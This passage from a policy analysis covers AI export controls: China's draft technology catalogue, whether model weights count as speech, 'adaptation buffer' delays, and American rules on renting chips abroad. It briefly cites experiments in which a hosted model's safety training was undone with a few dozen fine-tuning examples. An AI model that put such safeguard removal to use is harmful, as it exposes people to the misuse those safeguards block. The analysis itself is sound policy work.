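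Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could instead put dangerous models in a temporary control category and publish the technical limits. Developers would then know in advance which models were likely to worry the government. The bureau would still have to show that giving someone access to a model is an export.

### China's draft list

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement 48, issued on 16 October 2026, to add 40 technologies to a national catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban companies from exporting six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

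A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, the source code, the architecture and the developer's methods for training the model and running it faster. A company could therefore need a licence to share a training method even if it did not export the weights.

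ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had reached 10^26 training operations by 20 October, but it found four, including Kimi K3, with more than 2 trillion parameters. The counts differ because many Chinese developers, short of computing power, build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the parameters used for each token times the number of training tokens. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so its developer, Moonshot, would have to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If K3 used all 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, 6 trillion tokens would be enough.

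A developer could avoid the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but the top-ten condition might still apply to it. Officials could consider overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or the volume of use worldwide, so a cheap and popular model could qualify even if it was far from the most capable. The draft does not name a ranking organisation, and rankings often disagree, so a company might not know whether it needed a licence.

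The ministries also propose controls based on training data. They would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and would require a licence for those trained on "important data". China's internet regulator defines important data broadly as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1 percent important data, if the developer also meets several safety conditions. If officials measured that share in tokens, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens could use up to 20 billion tokens of important data.

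The licences and bans are only proposals, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. They must register before they sell a technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or let a foreigner take control of it, even if the deal was already under way. ChinaTalk connects the last requirement to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government had the deal reversed. Companies must also state who the recipient is and how it will use the technology, so officials will learn about model exports before they decide which ones to license.

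Whether a company needs a licence would also depend on how it supplies the model. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that hosted access and small versions running on a user's own device would fall outside the controls on restricted models. A company would need a licence to give the weights to a foreign customer or to move them to its own data centre abroad, though it might get automatic approval for the move.

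Not requiring an export licence for hosted access fits the aim of protecting Chinese technology, because customers receive only the model's replies and not its weights. It fits less well with the ministry's stated worry about misuse. A ministry spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems, and a foreign hacker could still use a restricted model for such an attack through a Chinese website.

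*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites analysts who present the list as a routine way to protect national security and prevent the loss of core technology. In ChinaTalk's view, too, protecting intellectual property is a large part of the purpose.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. In *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, Yulchon expects the ministries to settle the catalogue's scope after considering the comments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes the additions as a proposal. Both law firms may have written their notes before the consultation closed, so the notes are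 weak evidence of what happened afterwards. The registration requirement lasts until a final catalogue takes effect.

| Measure | Object controlled | Recipients covered | Treatment of open weights | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations | Foreign recipients, with easier terms for eighteen close allies | Exempt | Export licences, which the government never enforced for weights |
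| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including hosted access | All foreign persons, with an exemption for trusted partners from 26 June | No provision, since both models were closed | A licence requirement for one company |
| Announcement 48, October 2026 | Core technology of large models that meet any of three conditions, and other AI technologies | Recipients outside China | Exempt once public, with automatic approval possible for open-source technology | Registration now, with licences and bans to follow |

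The Chinese government has a lot of power over companies with offices, staff and data centres in China, as the Manus case shows. But its licensing system, like the American rule, depends on exporters to apply for licences.

### Are weights speech?

American controls face a constitutional objection that Chinese controls do not. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and the judges in Daniel Bernstein's case treated source code as a means of expression.

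Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. A person reading K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one per second would need about 89,000 years to finish and would learn very little. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

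An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a restriction and to make it as narrow as possible. The article says governments could still regulate AI systems but would have to be precise about what they were regulating.

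A model can still be expression even if people cannot read its weights, just as the music on a vinyl record is expression though nobody reads the grooves. However, a record plays what a musician performed, while a model can produce text that nobody has written or approved. The speech argument is more convincing for a developer's choices about how a model should answer than for the model's ability to find a flaw in a web browser. Courts might therefore scrutinize a limit on the opinions a model may express more strictly than a limit on its use for hacking.

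*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections before courts decide the question. Such a system would be more likely to survive if judges later decided that weights are speech.

Existing law suggests what such protections might involve. The judges in *Bernstein* faulted the encryption rules for their criteria, their deadlines and the lack of court review. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban. A licensing office for models could publish a list of dangerous abilities, test each model by a fixed date and prove its case to a judge before prolonging a refusal.

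The June letter to Anthropic had none of these protections. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the order a prior restraint because Anthropic needed the government's approval to operate an expressive system.

Deadlines could leave officials too little time to find a danger. British and American testers published a preliminary assessment of K3 about a week after Moonshot unveiled it, which suggests that early testing need not take months. But the assessment covered only hacking, and a study of whether a model can help people grow a virus in a laboratory would take much longer. Vagle's approach is therefore easier to apply to abilities that officials can test on a computer.

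### Why exempt published weights?

The Diffusion Rule and China's draft both exempt published weights, the form in which a model spreads most freely. The exemption makes sense for a model that is already public, since controls would come too late and, as Gomes argues, American free-speech law is an obstacle to them. Just Security argues that controls on the machines used to make advanced chips still impose real costs and delays, but that controls on AI models are unlikely to succeed because the technology spreads through open releases and developers on every continent.

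Stout adds that the American government could pursue the fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips alleged in Moonshot's case without restricting open weights. This argument addresses the alleged theft but not what a stranger might do with the published weights.

The exemption is much harder to defend for a model that nobody has published. In the earlier example with ten buyers, refusing the one dangerous buyer turned a loss of 118 into a gain of 72. If the seller couldn't get a licence for that buyer, it could publish the weights instead, which would give all ten the model and bring back the loss of 118. Most companies would not do this, because they would lose their income from the model. But a company that already planned to publish would face no control, even though its release could reach more dangerous people than any single sale.

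The gap matters more in China, where most of the leading companies publish their weights. ChinaTalk notes that these companies have an incentive to release large models before the new catalogue is final, because models that are already public will be exempt. The catalogue could therefore temporarily speed up the release of technology it is meant to keep in China.

China's draft may allow more control over a first publication than the American rule did. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, while the ministry promises easier procedures, such as automatic approval, for open-source exports. If a company needs even an automatic approval before it publishes a new model, officials could later make that approval harder to get. The registration form requires details of exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China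 isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models, though it is not doing so now.

A narrower exemption could cover models that are already public, and new ones that are no more dangerous, while requiring a test before anyone publishes a model with a new and serious ability. This would leave most open models unrestricted. But each government could apply it only to developers within its reach, so the United States could not have applied it to Moonshot. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls and should concentrate on regulating its use at home. Domestic rules can bind American hospitals, banks and cloud companies, but they can't stop someone abroad from using a published model against them.

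## Do controls buy time, and is the time worth the cost?

A government can't stop people from using a published model, but it may be able to delay when a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. Whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile depends on how people use the time and on the control's drawbacks.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should plan from the start for the end of the delay that controls provide. She was replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. She agrees that advanced models could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society isn't ready to prevent them. But she thinks trying to keep the models from terrorists permanently would fail, and would become more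 and more intrusive as it failed.

The best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Suppose a model that can guide a novice through an attack on a power grid costs $100 million to train today. If better algorithms keep halving the required computing power every eight months, and hardware gets 30 percent cheaper each year, a developer could match that model for about $6 million after two years and $375,000 after four.

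A government can find out who is building the most powerful models by watching a few enormous data centres. But to keep everyone from gaining a given ability, such as engineering smallpox, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

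Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a few frontier models and its wide, cheap availability. Developers can lengthen it by keeping weights private or publishing them later. Better forecasts also help, because defenders can start work before the capability arrives. Toner suggests that defenders train the companies that run power and water systems, build security software with the newest models, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile masks. She says she is not an expert in computer security or biosecurity, and offers these as examples of the scale of effort needed.

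She doesn't promise that this will work. Several new dangers might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control.

A delay of a few months helps defenders much more in some fields than in others. If a browser maker fixes a quarter of its remaining flaws each month, 32 percent are left after four months, whereas a water company that fixes 2 percent a month would still have 92 percent left. A new vaccine would probably take longer still. Defenders also need to use the frontier model during the delay, so an order that withdraws it from everyone, as the American order of June 2026 did at first, wastes some of that time.

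### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimates that open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. On hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute puts two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports two estimates from CAISI, the institute's American counterpart. In May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind. In July, it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which it treated as about six months older, although Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, only a little over four months later.

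These estimates show roughly how long defenders have between the release of a closed model and the arrival of a comparable open one, but not how much of that time is due to controls. Chinese developers would probably be behind even without controls, because they need time to learn what a rival has done and train a model that can do the same. If the gap is four months and they would have been three months behind with unlimited Nvidia chips, controls have added one month. If they would have been level, controls have added all four.

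Nobody can observe what would have happened without controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the current series of American chip controls to October 2022. Developers in both countries have changed their methods many times since. Chip shortages may have widened the gap while distillation narrowed it. If so, the gap could hold steady at four months even though chip controls work well, because distillation undoes much of their effect.

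The overall gap between models can also differ from the gap in the ability that matters most. K3 outscored GLM-5.2 at hacking, for example, but unlike the best closed models, it never achieved arbitrary code execution. A model that is four months behind on average could be a year behind at the most dangerous work, or less than four months behind in biology.

### Adding up the gains and losses

A simple formula sets the gains from delay against the losses:

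net value = D(h − b) + A − S

D is the delay, in months, that the control causes. For each month of delay, h is the harm the control prevents and b is the benefit that refused users lose. A is the value of the defences that people build because of the extra time, and S is the lasting loss from buyers who switch to rival suppliers and don't come back.

Suppose a control delays an ability by four months, refused users lose 3 a month, the extra defences built during the delay are worth 6, and the control causes lasting losses of 2. If the control prevents h of harm a month, its net value is 4(h − 3) + 6 − 2, which is positive when h is more than 2. If nobody builds any defences, h must be more than 3.5. In general, the control breaks even when h = b + (S − A)/D, where b is the monthly loss to refused users, S is the lasting losses, A is the value of the extra defences, and D is the delay in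 months.

| Case | D | b | A | S | Monthly harm prevented at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences built | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| No defences built | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Defences built, but many buyers leave for good | 4 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| A year's delay with the same defences | 12 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Control of one dangerous ability, no defences built | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

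A longer delay is not always better. In the fourth case, users go without the model for a year, but defenders build no more than they did in four months, so the control has to prevent more harm each month to be worthwhile. The control is easiest to justify in the last case, which might be help with pathogens, because refusing that help does little harm and gives few buyers a reason to leave.

In any real calculation, h is the least reliable number. Suppose the feared attack would cost 3,000. If h is 2, the control removes a monthly chance of 1 in 1,500, and if h is 3.5, it removes a chance of about 1 in 860. No expert can tell those odds apart for an attack that has never happened. The value of defences is easier to judge, because an official can at least check whether the water company has fixed its flaws.

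The answer also depends on whose losses count. Most of the people refused an American model live abroad. An American official who ignored most of their losses might put b at 1 instead of 3, and would then approve the control with no defences if it prevented more than 1.5 of harm a month. A free trader would object that the official had left out most of the losses.

### Buyers who turn elsewhere

In 2007 the United States began requiring licences for certain exports to China that might help its army. Ernest Liu, Yingyi Liu, Alexey Makarin and Xuan Wen studied the effects of this "China Rule". According to Stout, they found that it reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but also led the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents in the controlled technologies.

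More patents don't prove that the firms caught up, and the money they spent replacing products they used to buy was a cost to China. But a firm that has developed its own substitute has less reason to buy the American product when the control ends, so S can keep growing after D ends. Stout, who opposes most AI controls, concludes that they buy time at best and that their value depends on how the United States uses that time. Toner, who worries more about misuse, reaches much the same view.

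Buyers of AI models already have Chinese alternatives. National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the tokens processed on OpenRouter in mid-2026. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face were based on them. OpenRouter's customers want to switch easily between models, so its figures are probably weak evidence about large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

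It is hard to tell how much of this growth the controls caused, since Chinese models are also cheaper and anyone can download them. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, the day after the June order to Anthropic, as the market's reply, but Z.ai must have trained the model before it knew of the order. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen, a day after that, and had probably also done most of the work before the order. The order did give Z.ai a good sales argument, since no government could switch off GLM-5.2. A count of customers who left Anthropic in June and never returned would be much better evidence of S.

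Chip controls may have encouraged China's open releases. Dean Ball, quoted by Stout, calls the Chinese strategy partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". A company with too few chips to serve foreign customers can still give them the model file to run on computers they find themselves. If Ball is right, chip controls have increased the supply of open models, which are much harder to control than chips.

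Gomes warns that some refused users may also become harder to watch because they turn to private copies, offshore providers or smugglers. Suppose a monitored service stops half of the attacks its customers attempt. Refusing those customers reduces attacks only if fewer than half of the would-be attackers find an equally good model that nobody monitors. An attacker who has to use a model six months older will do less damage, which strengthens the case for refusal, but this advantage shrinks as open models improve.

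Gomes thinks a government could observe more of this demand by pairing restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidised access. That would also reduce b, because careful buyers would still get the model, but it would do little about people trying to avoid monitoring.

Restrictions on receiving models can push users elsewhere in the same way. After K3's release, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia sells chips to run such models and Microsoft rents out computers, so both had money at stake. Still, if an American customer moved to a host abroad, American investigators would have a harder time getting its records.

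### Control of rented chips

Computing power is easier to withhold than a file because nobody can copy it. When a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese developer, no other customer can use them during the rental, and the developer loses access to them when it ends.

The American rule of 19 November 2026 applies to such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to close a loophole in the existing controls on chip shipments. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will give companies from listed countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The listed countries are Macau and those under American arms embargoes, including China. A company counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

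The unit is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its rated speed, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s.

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 chips would take just over two years to perform the 2 × 10^25 or so operations used to train China's largest model. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for each copy of K3, so the same 750 chips could run 11 copies. The rule leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing power to run a modest service abroad but makes it very hard to train a frontier model there. Renting 700 chips in each of several places would not make training easier, because the rule adds together data centres that share work as a unified whole, as they would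 have to when training a single model.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the 2025 framework let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence if it qualified as a small order. The new rule also applies to data centre operators that had no part in importing the chips. If a foreign data centre can't or won't identify its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. WilmerHale doubts that the law gives the bureau authority for every part of the rule.

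Chips rented abroad supply about two-fifths of China's computing power for AI, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. If China lost all of that and spread the loss evenly, a training run that now takes three months would take five. The loss may be smaller. The BIS licensing rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies might rent chips in northern Virginia instead of Malaysia. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the rule made real progress but that closing some loopholes makes others more important. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide case by case, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

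### What has delayed GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next model?

On 26 November The Business Times reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, which was planned to have about 3 trillion parameters. One anonymous source said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, which would delay K3's successor, presumably Kimi K4.

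Z.ai had missed a date by weeks at most, while Moonshot was predicting what might happen if it lost everything it rents. The rule had been in force for only seven days and gave existing data centres three months to apply, so it can't explain much of a delay that had already happened. The claim about safeguards comes from one unnamed person, and someone at a company that is behind schedule may have a motive to blame the United States.

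Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that stopping distillation and restricting chips might slow a developer at different times. A developer first builds a model's basic abilities in pretraining, which takes enormous computing power, and then improves its performance on particular tasks in post-training. Distilled answers are useful mainly in post-training, so stopping distillation soon slows the smaller updates between flagship models, while losing chips slows the next flagship. Moonshot denies that K3's improvement came from distillation. If that is true, safeguards against distillation should matter less to Moonshot than access to chips.

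Even if a flagship model really is delayed, a smaller model might provide similar abilities sooner. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 will matter less to anyone who wants to use or misuse an open model.

Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would less than double its lag behind American models. A Moonshot model that is four months behind when it comes out falls further behind as American models improve. If Moonshot releases such a model every six months, its newest model is seven months behind on average. If it releases one every 12 months, the average is ten months. The delay would therefore add three months on average, or less for open models as a whole if Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai released a good model in between.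 It would add more if a chip shortage also made each new model weaker.

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced the safeguards against distillation to protect their own services, and no export licence was involved. Stout had argued that providers should police access in this way. If the safeguards did slow GLM-5.5, his argument gained some support in the same month that the government tightened the chip controls he criticises.

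### What still works after publication?

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* summarises his two main examples as the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models. He thinks controlling the weights themselves faces legal and practical obstacles.

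These chokepoints make sense because both involve a supplier who can refuse. A company that adapts K3 for a foreign police force has staff, a contract and an invoice, so a government can require it to get a licence. The police force could download K3 without help, but it might lack the engineers to train the model on its own records or connect it to its own databases.

Controls on customising services will do little to stop someone who only wants to remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. The controls will therefore slow an inexperienced government agency more than a skilled hacker. They would not have prevented ChatBIT either, because its Chinese developers adapted Llama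 themselves.

Khawam expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the United States does, and wants officials to learn what their existing powers can achieve before another crisis makes them improvise.

### Chinese chips and small models

Controls on computing power will buy less time if China can make enough chips of its own. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research organisation, estimates that China's several hundred older lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, can produce millions of high-end chips in 2026. Huawei will package them into AI accelerators. The institute wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales and upgrades of these machines based on what the machines can do, and to apply the restrictions to all of China, not just to companies named on export-control lists.

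David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says that China's best AI chips are much less capable than American ones and are falling further behind, largely because of controls. Stout thinks the gap is narrowing, and that China can make up for weaker chips with more of them and plentiful electricity. AEI's estimate is compatible with Feith's claim, since a country can make many chips that are each inferior. But a developer using weaker chips has to keep more of them working together for months, and having many chips doesn't guarantee that it can.

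Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign controls later. Like the China Rule, chip controls would then cause a delay first and lasting harm afterwards.

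Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, since one that makes its algorithms twice as efficient can train the same model with half the chips. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive models. The shortage still puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage, because developers with more chips can use the same algorithms.

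Small models are a bigger problem for chip controls. Gomes gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with compressed versions that people can run on their own machines. Toner notes that a capability that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a powerful laptop a couple of years later. She calls chip controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but realistic for limiting how many organisations can build the enormous clusters that train frontier models. Supporters can therefore expect chip controls to delay new dangerous models, but not to stop people from running existing ones.

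### Costs in third countries

Much of the burden of the November rule falls on companies outside the United States and China. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a late licence can delay a data centre, cut its revenue and reduce the value of the chips that secure its loans. The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries applies even to buyers with no Chinese customers. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the sales monthly. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia does not need.

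BIS had reasons for choosing these countries. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth among the world's importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. But a country-wide licence requirement also burdens honest buyers there and gives them a reason to consider buying from Huawei.

Denying someone chips wastes less than denying them a copy of a model, because another customer can use the chips. By late November, Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The Business Times cites an index in which the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The price might have fallen anyway, but one would expect a fall if Chinese companies were giving up chips that others could then rent. In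 the formula, cheaper chips for other users offset part of b.

### Why one country's delay is short

A delay lasts only until one capable company releases a model with the withheld ability. If American companies held back an ability for a year and a Chinese company published a model with it after four months, the American policy would have delayed access by at most four months, and American companies might already have lost customers. If Chinese companies also waited a year, defenders would have the full 12 months to prepare.

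China's draft export controls could let Beijing hold a model back, but it would need a reason to. Releasing models openly has won Chinese companies users and reputation around the world at the expense of revenue, according to ChinaTalk. Each government therefore has something to gain by leaving the other to refuse dangerous customers, because it can sell to the ordinary customers who leave as a result. This incentive is weakest for help with pathogens, since an outbreak could kill people in both countries and few ordinary customers would leave because a model refused such help.

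Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Toner thinks features built into chips might help verify an American-Chinese agreement on advanced AI, though she says they need much more technical work. If both countries withheld the same ability, refused buyers would have no rival to turn to, so S would be close to zero until developers in a third country caught up.
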